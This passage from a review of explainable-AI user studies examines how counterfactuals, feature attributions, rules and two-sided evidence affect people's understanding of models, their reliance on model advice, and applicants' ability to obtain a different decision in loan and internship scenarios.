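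It's also doubtful that the first task measures understanding of the model, because participants could see the AI's price as they made their estimates. In the third task, their errors tended to be larger when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI, so moving closer to the AI's price in the first task would probably have improved their estimates. The interval group may simply have been more willing to follow the AI, which would also explain why they chose it more often later. The experiment can't show whether this extra reliance was justified, because the researchers didn't vary the model's accuracy.

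Predicting the AI's price without seeing it is a more direct test of understanding, and none of the explanations significantly improved it.

VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, provide better evidence for ranges. They showed 252 people loan decisions with counterfactuals, which gave some participants exact values and others ranges. The model had only four features: the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, and the size and length of the loan. People with ranges did significantly better than those with exact values on 12 questions relevant to recourse, meaning what an applicant can do to get a different decision. They also answered more confidently and felt they understood the system better.

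A range can answer some of these questions directly. If an applicant knows only that an income of $1,000 would lead to approval, they can't be sure that $1,200 would too. They can be sure if the explanation gives a range of $1,000 to $1,500. This helps somebody plan what to do next, but it may not help them predict the model's decisions once they can no longer see the explanation. Participants in Röber and colleagues' study had to make such predictions for a model with ten features, which could be why they did no better with ranges.

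### Weights and rules

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested more directly whether people can remember an explanation. The researchers trained neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms as edible or poisonous, using six features for each. They fitted two simple imitations of each network, a linear model and a small decision tree. Of the 340 participants, some saw the linear model's weights, some saw the tree's rules, and others saw a mixture of the two.

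Each participant predicted the network's output 40 times, then tried 40 times to change it by altering one feature. They could see the explanation in some trials and worked from memory in others.

When people could see the rules, they correctly predicted 74.8% of the outputs for wines and 78.7% for mushrooms. When they had to remember the rules, they got 63.9% right for both. People who had been shown weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view, which the researchers take as a sign that weights are easier to remember. The wine results fit this, because people predicted 72.3% of the outputs correctly from remembered weights, significantly more than from remembered rules. But for mushrooms, people got only 65.6% right even when they could see the weights, so their accuracy had less room to fall without them.

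The patterns in the mushroom data were less linear, which may explain why the tree worked better there. A tree would also suit the lender's rule, which combines conditions with "and" and "or", better than a list of weights would. So the choice between weights and rules may depend on what the model has learned as well as on the reader.

Even where weights suit the model, people may not use them as intended. The researchers asked 24 students to think aloud as they worked, and simulated their strategies on a computer. For wines, simulated users who tried to calculate the weighted sum mentally got 48.1% right, no better than guessing, while those who used the weights in another way got 73.3%. The wine features had larger values, which makes the mental arithmetic harder.

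Changing the output was harder than predicting it. For wines, people succeeded in 43.6% of attempts with weights and 26.8% with rules, while for mushrooms the difference was not significant. People with rules tended to make smaller changes, probably because they remembered the tree's thresholds and moved a feature just past one. But the network's output may change at different values from the tree's, and in the computer simulation, larger changes worked better. The tree and the linear model each agreed with the network on 90% of the inputs that people saw, so a model that imitates a network can match it on most inputs and still mislead people about how to change its output.

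These results come from people who could already read the explanations. Another 300 people, nearly half of everyone who tried, failed a short comprehension test and didn't take part. Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how much either type helped compared with none.

### Reading too much into an explanation

Explanations do little to help people simulate a model, perhaps partly because people draw conclusions the explanations don't support. The 2025 proposal to pair explanations tries to solve this problem, and an earlier experiment measured it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people in the UK four types of explanation for models that predicted the risk of a disease. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models were a logistic regression and a decision tree,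 simple enough for all the explanations to be exactly right.

For each explanation, people judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". They could check one statement against the explanation, but the explanation didn't give enough information to judge the other, so the right answer for that one was "cannot infer".

| Explanation | What people could learn from it | What it left open | Correct on what they could learn |
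|---|---|---|---|
| Map of outputs for two features | how changing the two features affects the output | how important the two features are | 85% |
| Feature importance chart | how important each feature is overall | whether a feature raises or lowers the risk | 68% |
| Counterfactual | what one particular change would do | how important the changed features are | 53% |
| The model itself | how the model is built | the combined effect of several features | 50% |

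For all four types, people did worse on questions that the explanation did not cover. They did best on these with counterfactuals, but only 39% of their answers were right, compared with 33% for random guessing. Many assumed that the features in a counterfactual or a map were the most important ones. Others inferred a direction from the importance chart, for example that a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, although the chart showed only how much each feature mattered.

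People who misread the importance chart in this way were more confident than those who recognised its limits. But on the question about what people could check, those who answered correctly were more confident than those who got it wrong, for every explanation type.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand most easily are also the most misleading. This fits the finding that people read maps and importance charts more accurately than counterfactuals but over-interpreted them more. However, people found the models themselves hard to read and still over-interpreted them significantly more than counterfactuals, and not significantly less than maps and importance charts. So a hard-to-read explanation doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Some of the differences could also come from the questions, which varied by type of explanation, although the researchers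 tried to make them equally hard.

People can also read the ranking in an attribution correctly without knowing what its numbers mean. In Rago and colleagues' experiment with the cancer-risk calculator, 72% of the public and 86% of the medical students correctly named the most important feature for at least three of the four explanations they saw. But participants also had to choose the right description of the numbers from four options, just after reading a page that gave the answer in similar words. Only the medical students did reliably better than chance, and only for Occlusion-1, the simpler of the two attribution methods. Their estimated chance of choosing correctly was about 39%, compared with 25% for guessing.

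### Text, charts and tables

The display format affects how people feel about an explanation, but there is less evidence that it affects what they learn. In the cancer-risk study, sentences made members of the public feel they understood more, but the results for trust were less consistent. The public trusted Occlusion-1 sentences more than SHAP charts, while medical students trusted Occlusion-1 charts more than SHAP charts but showed no clear preference for the sentences. Using the same display for patients and doctors might therefore suit only one group.

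VanNostrand and colleagues tested counterfactuals that gave either a single point or a range, and presented each type as numbers, sentences or pictures. For these loan decisions, whether the counterfactual gave a point or a range significantly affected how well people understood it, but the display didn't. The display did change how quickly people answered and how much ranges increased their confidence.

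Differences in how explanations are displayed may also explain why studies disagree about which type people find easiest to understand. Xuan and colleagues presented feature importance as a bar chart and counterfactuals as sentences, and people rated the counterfactuals harder to understand. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues put both types into sentences about credit decisions. About 75% of participants found the counterfactuals understandable, compared with about 70% for plain lists of the most important features. The studies differed in other ways too, so display is only one possible cause.

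Their 280 participants also disliked very short explanations. Only about 35% thought an explanation with one feature was detailed enough, compared with about 60% for three features. Participants said that adding features made plain lists easier to understand but made little difference to counterfactuals. They found that adding features made longer sentences harder to understand when these also described a change that would not affect the decision ("even if..."). The study did not test whether participants understood any of the explanations, so its results are more useful for writing a letter people will like than one they will learn from.

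A similar choice arises within a single attribution method. Collaris, Liang and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* that SHAP's waterfall and force plots show more than a standard bar chart, including that the contributions add up, but may be less simple. Applicant A might need that extra information to see why the evidence for refusal adds up to more than the difference it is supposed to explain.

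### Do more faithful attributions help?

Developers of explanation methods often try to make explanations more faithful to the model, and usually assume that this will help people understand it better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by making attributions wrong by known amounts.

The researchers showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each line's class depended on a peak or valley hidden among random ups and downs of about the same size. A coloured highlight marked the part of the line the AI supposedly used. It didn't reveal the class, so people had to work out the rule from the line under it. For some groups, the researchers shifted the highlight so that only part of it covered the right place. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's output for 20 new lines,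 with highlights but no feedback.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | Average correct predictions | Described the rule correctly afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 people |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 people |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 people |

People did significantly worse with highlights that were 70% or 55% correct than with 100% correct ones. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so we can't tell whether a small improvement in faithfulness would help.

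Baer and colleagues suggest that below some threshold, further errors do no more harm, because accuracy hardly fell when the share of correct highlights dropped from 70% to 55%. But guessing would produce 50% correct answers, and the group with 70% correct highlights was already at 54.4%, so accuracy had little room to fall whether or not a threshold exists. The experiment also had no group without highlights, so it doesn't show whether the worst ones were useless or misleading.

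Even perfect highlights helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 outputs correctly, while many others stayed near chance. Predicting outputs is also an incomplete test of understanding, because only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to connect the highlighted shapes with the two classes without being able to put this into words.

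Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how well participants predicted the model's behavior. Ratings and prediction accuracy were weakly to moderately related when the highlights were perfect, and mostly unrelated otherwise. In the group with the least accurate highlights, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although nobody in that group got more than 75% of the predictions right.

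## Which explanations help people decide when to rely on a model?

In the house-price experiment with interval counterfactuals, people who got ranges chose the AI's estimates more often than people who got no explanation. Röber and colleagues call this "demonstrated trust" because they measured people's choices instead of asking how they felt. But choosing a model more often helps only if the model is right. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) defines appropriate reliance as trust that matches what a system can do, so both too much trust and too little are failures.

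If an explanation persuaded a loan officer to accept every recommendation, it would score perfectly on trust. But the lender would then have no reason to employ the officer, because the model alone would make the same decisions.

### Measuring reliance

Researchers usually measure reliance with two rates. Over-reliance is the share of the model's wrong answers that a person follows, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the person rejects. If the decision has only two options, these rates determine how often the person is right:

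accuracy = a(1 − U) + (1 − a)(1 − O)

where a is the model's accuracy, U is under-reliance and O is over-reliance.

Suppose a lender's model makes the right recommendation on 80 of 100 applications. A loan officer rejects 30% of the right recommendations (under-reliance) and follows 40% of the wrong ones (over-reliance), so makes 56 + 12 = 68 correct decisions. The lender then adds an explanation that makes the officer 10 percentage points more likely to follow any recommendation, right or wrong. Under-reliance falls to 20%, over-reliance rises to 50%, and the officer makes 64 + 10 = 74 correct decisions.

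The officer's accuracy has improved, but the officer is no better at telling good advice from bad. The officer would have made 80 correct decisions by following the model every time. With a model that was right only half the time, the officer would have been right 65% of the time with or without the same explanation. If an experiment measures only accuracy, a merely persuasive explanation can look useful as long as the model is accurate enough.

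### Explanations that persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier studies in which explanations helped people make better decisions, but in every one the AI would have done better alone. In one study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

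They therefore ran experiments with an AI that was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words that LIME had picked out.

People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations didn't improve the results further. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88%. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Book reviews were a partial exception, since people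 who saw an explanation caught more of the AI's mistakes than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, which may have made them more sceptical.

The experiments also tested the effect of showing negative evidence. Some participants saw only the words that supported the AI's answer, while others also saw the words that supported the opposite answer, in a different colour. In a pilot study, showing both sets of words led to less over-reliance, but it also helped less when the AI was right. The main study found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the two versions.

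Bansal and colleagues then tried to get the benefits of both by showing the opposing words only when the AI's confidence was below its median. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. One reason may be that people who doubt the AI still have to work out the right answer. This method also gives no warning about mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

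*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes timing the opposing evidence by the user's trust instead of the AI's confidence. The system would give reasons why its answer might be wrong when the user seems most ready to accept that answer. This could help when the AI is confidently wrong, but it requires a way to detect the user's trust at that moment.

### Evidence without a recommendation

A more radical option is to remove the recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. When Miller described them to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster, although the names favoured Prudence.

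Miller argues that most explainable AI resembles Bluster, because a recommendation encourages people to fixate on one option and the explanation then justifies it. Miller's earlier work argued for contrastive explanations, but the 2023 paper puts them in the same category because they give reasons for the recommended option and against the others. Someone who suspects that another option is right is therefore given no reasons to choose it.

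The alternative, which Miller calls evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each option and lets the person decide. It draws on research suggesting that experts use intuition to pick a few likely options and then look for evidence about each, so Miller warns against designs that try to suppress intuition. The approach is meant for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider. A doctor choosing between diagnoses might want it, but somebody checking thousands of card payments an hour probably wouldn't.

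Le and colleagues tested the idea in the house-price experiment that gave people weighted evidence for three price bands. They randomly assigned 302 people to three groups. The first group saw the model's prediction with the evidence for and against it. The second saw the same evidence but not the prediction, and wasn't told which price band the evidence was about. The third saw the evidence for and against every price band, but no prediction. Everyone judged 12 houses, and the model was wrong about six of them.

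| Average result | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for every price band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

For the two groups that didn't see the prediction, over-reliance and under-reliance measure only whether people reached the same answer as the model, which they could have done on their own.

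People over-relied on the model much less when they saw evidence for every option than when they saw the ordinary recommendation. Hiding the recommendation may explain the whole reduction, because over-reliance was just as low in the group that saw evidence only for the hidden prediction. Evidence for every option does seem to have reduced under-reliance, which was 24% instead of 41%. This makes sense, because people can hardly use evidence if they don't know which price it refers to. In a second experiment, participants who had to explain their answers described much the same problem. When the evidence had no labels, they often ignored it and relied on the features of the house.

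We can measure how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones by comparing how often they agreed with the model in each case. When people saw a recommendation, they agreed with 82% of the model's right answers and 74% of its wrong ones, a gap of 8 percentage points. When they saw evidence for every option, the gap was 22 points. Some of this gap would exist without any AI, because people also get some houses right on their own, and the experiment had no unaided group. But the difference between the two gaps is large, and it is the best support here for the idea that showing evidence for every option helps people judge a model's answers.

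No group saw both a recommendation and the evidence for every option, so we can't tell whether a lender that wants to keep its recommendations could reduce over-reliance by adding evidence for the alternatives. The results from Bansal and colleagues suggest that any benefit would be small.

The Brier scores also show how limited the improvement was. Participants divided 100 points between the three price bands according to how likely each seemed. The Brier score is the average of

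(C − A)²

where C is the likelihood a person gave to their chosen answer, and A is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Somebody who is 70% sure scores 0.09 when right and 0.49 when wrong. Evidence for every option produced a significantly better score than either alternative. But a person who was exactly 50% sure of every answer would score 0.25 whether they were right or wrong, which is better than the average in all three groups.

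The result also depends on how often the model was wrong. It was wrong half the time, so avoiding over-reliance mattered as much as avoiding under-reliance. If people over-relied and under-relied at the same rates but the model were right nine times out of ten, those with a recommendation would be right up to 77% of the time, compared with at most 73% for those with evidence for every option. By this calculation, the ordinary recommendation would produce more right answers whenever the model's accuracy was above about 76%. People might behave differently with a better model, but a lender with a very accurate one shouldn't assume that removing its recommendations would improve decisions.

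### When the evidence misleads

The evidence comes from the same model as the recommendation, so it can be wrong in the same way. For one house in the second experiment, all the evidence about the medium price band supported it, and strong evidence counted against the high band. All the participants chose "medium", but the right answer was "high".

Showing evidence for every option worked better when the model was uncertain. For another house, the evidence for the low and medium bands was about equally mixed. Participants noticed this, and some used their own knowledge of houses to decide. Showing only the recommendation "medium" would have hidden how close the decision was.

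This suggests that two-sided evidence can show when a model is uncertain, but not when it is confident and wrong. To catch those errors, a person needs information that the model lacks or has used incorrectly. A loan officer might know, for example, that an applicant's missed payments were a bank's error.

A language model could also produce the arguments for both sides. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) cites a fact-checking study in which people saw reasons why a claim might be true and why it might be false. Seeing both reduced their reliance on the language model's wrong answers.

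### Four explanation types for the same loan decisions

Most of these experiments varied how much evidence people saw, but not the type of explanation. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, compared four types using the same model and the same loan applications. They assigned 288 people to six groups. One had no AI and another saw only the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four also saw one of these explanations:

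- the three most similar past applications, with the AI's prediction for each
- a bar chart of SHAP values
- a rule that almost always leads to the AI's prediction
- three counterfactuals, with the changed features highlighted

Participants practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided eight more without it. They could earn a bonus for each right answer. The interface showed the AI's accuracy on test data, 83%, but the researchers had chosen cases in which it was right only five times out of eight.

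Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, the SHAP charts didn't produce the most accurate decisions. No explanation type met the strict significance threshold of 0.01, which the researchers had set in advance because they were testing several hypotheses. Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015), followed by SHAP (p = 0.035). These comparisons appear to be with the group that had no AI, and the two estimated improvements were almost the same. Direct comparisons between the groups found no significant differences either, so the experiment doesn't show that counterfactuals are better than attributions. People rated counterfactuals as significantly harder to understand than SHAP charts.

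A follow-up analysis separated the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong. Counterfactuals improved accuracy by an estimated 0.87 in log odds, but this improvement was 0.84 smaller when the AI was right. If the analysis was set up in the usual way, the 0.87 applies to cases where the AI was wrong. Nearly all of the benefit would then come from reducing over-reliance, because people rejected wrong advice more often.

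Cau and Spano interpret the results differently. They suggest that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct predictions, but also that counterfactuals may sometimes have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. These can't both be true when the choice is between accepting and rejecting a loan, because anyone who follows a correct prediction is right. The analysis was exploratory, so even the more favourable interpretation needs to be confirmed by another experiment.

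The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than any explanation. These are the average rates at which people agreed with it:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 88% | 57% |
| AI was wrong | 79% | 72% |

Overall, people agreed with 69% of the AI's right answers and 77% of its wrong ones. They made the correct decision 52% of the time, so they would have done better by always following the AI, which was right in 62.5% of these cases. With only eight applications, a few unusual ones could have caused these results. Still, people could not tell when the AI was wrong, even with a prediction, a confidence score and often an explanation.

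People who know the subject may get more from the same explanations. Cau and Spano report that Wang and Yin (2022) compared counterfactuals, similar past cases and two kinds of feature attribution as explanations for predictions of reoffending. When people had some knowledge of the subject, charts of each feature's contribution came closest to helping them understand the model, recognise its uncertainty and trust it to the right degree. Most of Cau and Spano's participants had little experience of loan decisions, which may be one reason the SHAP charts helped them so little.

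### Counterfactuals and wrong advice

Counterfactuals could plausibly reduce over-reliance by making the reader consider what would change the model's answer. If the required change seems absurd, the reader may start to doubt the model. An attribution, by contrast, lists what led to the answer, so it can easily read like an argument for it.

In *Understanding the effect of counterfactual explanations on trust*, Lee and Chew (2023) tested this with seven therapists and ten people without clinical training. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to their mouth and assessed the quality of the movement with a neural network's help. They saw either the three most important features according to SHAP or counterfactuals, such as how much less an elbow would have to bend for the network to give a lower score.

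Over-reliance was 21% lower with counterfactuals than with the important features. But people still did worse with the network's wrong advice than they did alone. This table shows how far their F1 score fell:

| | Important features | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 8.6 points | 2.8 points |
| People without clinical training | 18.0 points | 14.0 points |

The therapists lost less with both types of explanation, so expertise may protect people from bad advice at least as much as the choice of explanation does.

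Participants rated their trust in the system at 74 out of 100 with important features and 45 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew consider the lower rating better, because the network was right in only three of the eight cases. That is fair for those cases, but any explanation that makes people suspicious will look good in a study where the AI is usually wrong. The network did much better in its ordinary tests, so a therapist who trusted it that little in daily use might reject a lot of good advice.

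The study was also small. It showed the important features in a radar chart comparing the patient's two arms, but gave the counterfactuals as text. Reading text may have slowed people down and made them think, regardless of its content.

### Answering what the user was about to say

A system that gives contrastive explanations usually has to guess the foil, the alternative a person has in mind. Buçinca and colleagues trained a second model on people's earlier decisions to predict the answer a person was likely to give.

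In one experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests Pilates, but many people would choose resistance training. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of Pilates, including its intensity and the fact that Natalie can do it indoors. The contrastive explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but Pilates does more for flexibility. The system uses contrastive attribution to find this difference.

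Participants did five tasks alone, then 14 with their assigned kind of help, then five more alone. The researchers measured learning by how well people did on the last five tasks, after adjusting for how well they did on the first five.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanation | Contrast with a predicted answer | Contrast with the person's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers alone, afterwards | 32% | 39% | 47% | 43% |
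| Right answers with help | – | 58% | 56% | 57% |
| Over-reliance | – | 58% | 58% | 59% |

People learned significantly more from explanations that addressed the answer they were predicted to give than from ordinary explanations. Predicting people's answers also worked at least as well as asking for them first, and people liked it better. Using a randomly chosen foil led to slightly less learning (41%), but the difference wasn't significant, perhaps because most of the seven exercises were reasonable suggestions.

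None of this reduced over-reliance. Contrastive explanations had little chance to do so in this experiment, because whenever the AI was wrong, the foil was an even less suitable exercise. The explanation correctly presented the AI's answer as the better of the two, so people had no reason to look for a third. In practice, users will sometimes expect the right answer when the model is wrong. A contrastive explanation might then expose the mistake, but it might also lead the user to abandon the right answer, as Miller fears.

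The gain in learning could still help people decide later when to rely on the model, because somebody who knows more about exercise is better able to recognise a bad suggestion. But Buçinca and colleagues tested people only immediately after the tasks, so we don't know whether the knowledge lasts.

### People who enjoy thinking

If over-reliance comes from not thinking hard enough about explanations, people who enjoy thinking should be less prone to it. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition and measure it by asking people, for example, whether they prefer complex problems to simple ones.

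Cau and Spano split their participants at the median score for need for cognition. Among people who saw explanations, the high scorers did not make more correct loan decisions than the low scorers or find the task easier. Both groups said the explanation mattered more to their decisions than the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in how much people with high and low need for cognition learned from contrastive explanations.

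Need for cognition might matter only in particular situations. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalyzed the loan experiment and one about job applications. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, feature attributions reduced over-reliance among people with a low need for cognition but increased it among those with a high one, compared with rules or summaries of the whole model. A detailed case for the wrong answer may more easily persuade people who enjoy analysis. But the result comes from only 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = 0.041).

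In the exercise experiment, actively open-minded thinking, which includes a willingness to weigh evidence against one's own beliefs, was a better predictor of performance. After contrastive explanations with a predicted answer, people who scored highly on this trait got 52% of the final tasks right, compared with 42% for those with low scores.

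## Which explanations help someone change a decision made about them?

Unlike a loan officer, who can overrule a model, an applicant usually has to accept a refusal or apply again. Counterfactuals seem ideal for recourse (getting a different decision next time) because they describe a change that would have worked. Most research on recourse assumes that they are the best type of explanation, but the first experiment to compare them with other types for this purpose appeared only in 2025.

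### How counterfactuals became the standard

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) traces the field back to the 2017 paper by Wachter and colleagues. Researchers have since published more than 350 algorithms for generating counterfactuals, many of them for recourse. But Keane and colleagues surveyed over 100 such methods and found that only 21% had been tested with users. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also notes that researchers have typically considered only one kind of counterfactual, the closest input with a different output.

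Companies have their own reasons to like counterfactuals. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out that a lender that explains its decisions this way can use as complex a model as it likes, keep the model secret, generate the explanations automatically and appear to comply with the law. These benefits to the lender are not evidence that counterfactuals help the applicant.

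Reason codes, the older alternative to counterfactuals in American lending, list the features that counted most in a decision, ranked but without numbers. Barocas and colleagues view reason codes mainly as a justification for the decision and counterfactuals as guidance for the next attempt. A counterfactual should therefore be more useful to an applicant who wants to reapply, provided its guidance is good.

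### What the lender doesn't know

Suppose a lender gives one point for every $10,000 of income and one point for every year in the current job, and approves anyone with at least 8 points. Applicant E earns $40,000 and has spent three years in the current job, which makes 7 points. The lender tells E that an income of $50,000 would have led to approval.

| What E does next | Income | Years in job | Points | Output |
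|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing and reapplies at once | $40,000 | 3 | 7 | refuse |
| Moves to a job that pays $50,000 | $50,000 | 0 | 5 | refuse |
| Stays six months and gets a $5,000 raise | $45,000 | 3.5 | 8 | approve |
| Stays a year without a raise | $40,000 | 4 | 8 | approve |

The counterfactual is true, but if E follows it by changing jobs, E ends up further from approval than before. Barocas and colleagues make this point with the same two features. People change features through their actions, and one action often changes several features. The lender could add "with everything else unchanged", but E doesn't know that the model uses length of employment and so has no reason to protect it.

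The lender also has to decide which change is smallest. E could have qualified with $10,000 more income or one more year in the job. If the spread of the lender's data makes $5,000 equivalent to a year, the extra year is the smaller change. If another lender's data makes $20,000 equivalent to a year, the extra income is smaller. Neither calculation measures how hard each change would be for E.

Only E knows that, and it may depend on things that have nothing to do with credit. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance shouldn't stay in the old one to get a loan. A parent may be unable to work more shifts because of childcare. A lender could give better advice if it knew about applicants' health, families and plans, but Barocas and colleagues object that collecting this information would invade applicants' privacy. They call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have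 to intrude on people's lives to respect their choices.

Applicants also need time to make changes, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. Wachter and colleagues argue that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that anyone who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. This would protect applicants, but lenders might then ask for larger changes than the current model requires.

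Counterfactual explanations can also assume that moving a feature in the recommended direction always helps and that the model's decision is just yes or no. But a model might favour people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have spent five or more, so an applicant who waits too long would miss the target. Loan decisions are also rarely just yes or no, because the lender sets an interest rate too. A counterfactual that leads to an expensive loan may not help somebody who wants a cheap one, and the lender could choose whichever target rate earns it the most.

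These arguments show how counterfactuals could fail, but Barocas and colleagues didn't test whether applicants would do better with anything else.

### Planning courses for rejected applicants

Upadhyay and colleagues ran three experiments in which people acted as career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship. Each student's résumé showed four skills, rated from 0 to 5 stars. Participants could choose up to four courses over the next three semesters, and each course added one star to one skill. A logistic regression with weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 then determined whether the student would be accepted. Every student needed at least three more stars to be accepted.

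In the first experiment, every participant did some tasks with a counterfactual explanation of the original rejection and others with reason codes. The counterfactual showed one improved set of ratings that would have been enough to avoid rejection, while the reason codes ranked the three skills with the largest weights.

Participants had to find a plan that was quick as well as successful. They read that the students were short of money and might be evicted, and they earned a bonus of 5 cents for a successful plan that took two semesters and 1 cent for one that took three. But some courses ran only in certain semesters, and neither the model nor the explanations took the timetable into account. In some tasks the advice fitted the timetable, so following it took two semesters. In others the advice clashed with the timetable, and following it took three semesters although a two-semester plan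 existed.

The second experiment compared reason codes with feature attributions, shown as a bar chart that also indicated how much more one skill mattered than another. The third compared reason codes with two counterfactuals shown side by side. The researchers analysed results from 100 people in each of the first two experiments and 102 in the third. The average numbers of semesters include only successful applications.

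| Experiment and explanation | Accepted | Semesters when the timetable fitted | Semesters when it clashed | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 | 74% |
| 1: reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 | 26% |
| 2: feature attributions | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 | 76% |
| 2: reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 | 24% |
| 3: two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 | 75% |
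| 3: reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 | 25% |

The researchers had expected a counterfactual to get more students accepted than reason codes, but the difference in the first experiment wasn't significant. This is surprising because a plan that included every course the counterfactual called for was certain to succeed. Participants must therefore have left out at least one of those courses in about a fifth of the tasks. Some said they departed from the advice to save time, and they had to guess which other skills would make up for the missing courses.

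When the timetable clashed, counterfactuals led to much slower plans. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, and those made with counterfactuals averaged 2.90, so only about one in ten took two. With reason codes, about half did. Most people with a counterfactual followed it, while people with reason codes more often looked for a compromise, such as choosing the second most important skill because courses in the most important one started too late. When the timetable fitted, counterfactuals led to slightly but significantly faster plans.

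Feature attributions, which added magnitudes to the reason codes, made no significant difference to acceptance, and they led to significantly slower plans when the timetable clashed. The attribution bars seem to have drawn people to the top skill even when its courses came late. One participant chose two astronomy courses because astronomy looked almost twice as important as anything else.

Showing people two counterfactuals did raise acceptance significantly, from 72.3% to 88.1%. It also worked well in a third kind of task, where the timetable fitted only one of the two suggestions. Successful plans in that task took 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 for reason codes. But when neither suggestion fitted, people usually followed one of them anyway, and some felt they had no choice.

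Whether two counterfactuals are better than reason codes in that situation depends on how much a delay matters to the applicant. Assuming the overall acceptance rates also applied when the timetable clashed, a rough calculation shows that the two counterfactuals are better if an internship after three semesters is worth at least three quarters as much as one after two. The experiment's bonus made the later internship worth only a fifth as much, which strongly favoured reason codes. That ratio might be right for a student facing eviction, but many applicants would rather be accepted late than rejected again.

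In every experiment, about three quarters of participants preferred the other explanation to reason codes. They liked the exact numbers in the counterfactuals and the visual comparison in the bar charts. Here too, people's preferences were a poor guide to how well they did, although in the third experiment the explanation they preferred did get more students accepted. The way the researchers asked may have affected the answers, because they showed participants a rejected résumé and both explanations but not the timetable that had made reason codes useful.

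### From four skills to a loan

The internship task suited reason codes unusually well. Every course added exactly one star, so participants could tell from the ranking which course would help most. But a loan applicant who sees "income" ranked above "length of employment" can't tell whether an extra $1,000 would help more than an extra month of employment. The internship task also had only four skills, so participants could work out the whole order from a list of three. In a model with 20 features, a list of four would leave 16 unranked.

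Reason codes also don't specify how much someone needs to change. An applicant who learns only that their income counted against them might need another $2,000 or another $20,000. This omission mattered less in the experiment, because every student needed at least three stars and nobody could add more than four.

The model was also a simple weighted sum, so strength in one skill could make up for weakness in another. The lender's original rule doesn't work like this. Applicant B lacks three things, but a clean history and one of the other two would be enough. Reason codes that listed all three would suggest that B needs to fix everything, and someone who fixed only the first would be refused again. A counterfactual would avoid both mistakes.

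Upadhyay and colleagues argue, however, that the case where the counterfactual clashes with a person's circumstances is more realistic than the case where it fits, because real life has more unknown circumstances than their task. No algorithm can know everything that matters to an applicant, but that doesn't mean its advice will usually be unsuitable. The researchers designed the clash so that following the counterfactual would be slow. The result shows that counterfactuals can make people worse off than a simple list, but not how often this happens. The participants were also planning for fictional students, and people who know their own circumstances may be readier to reject advice that doesn't suit them.

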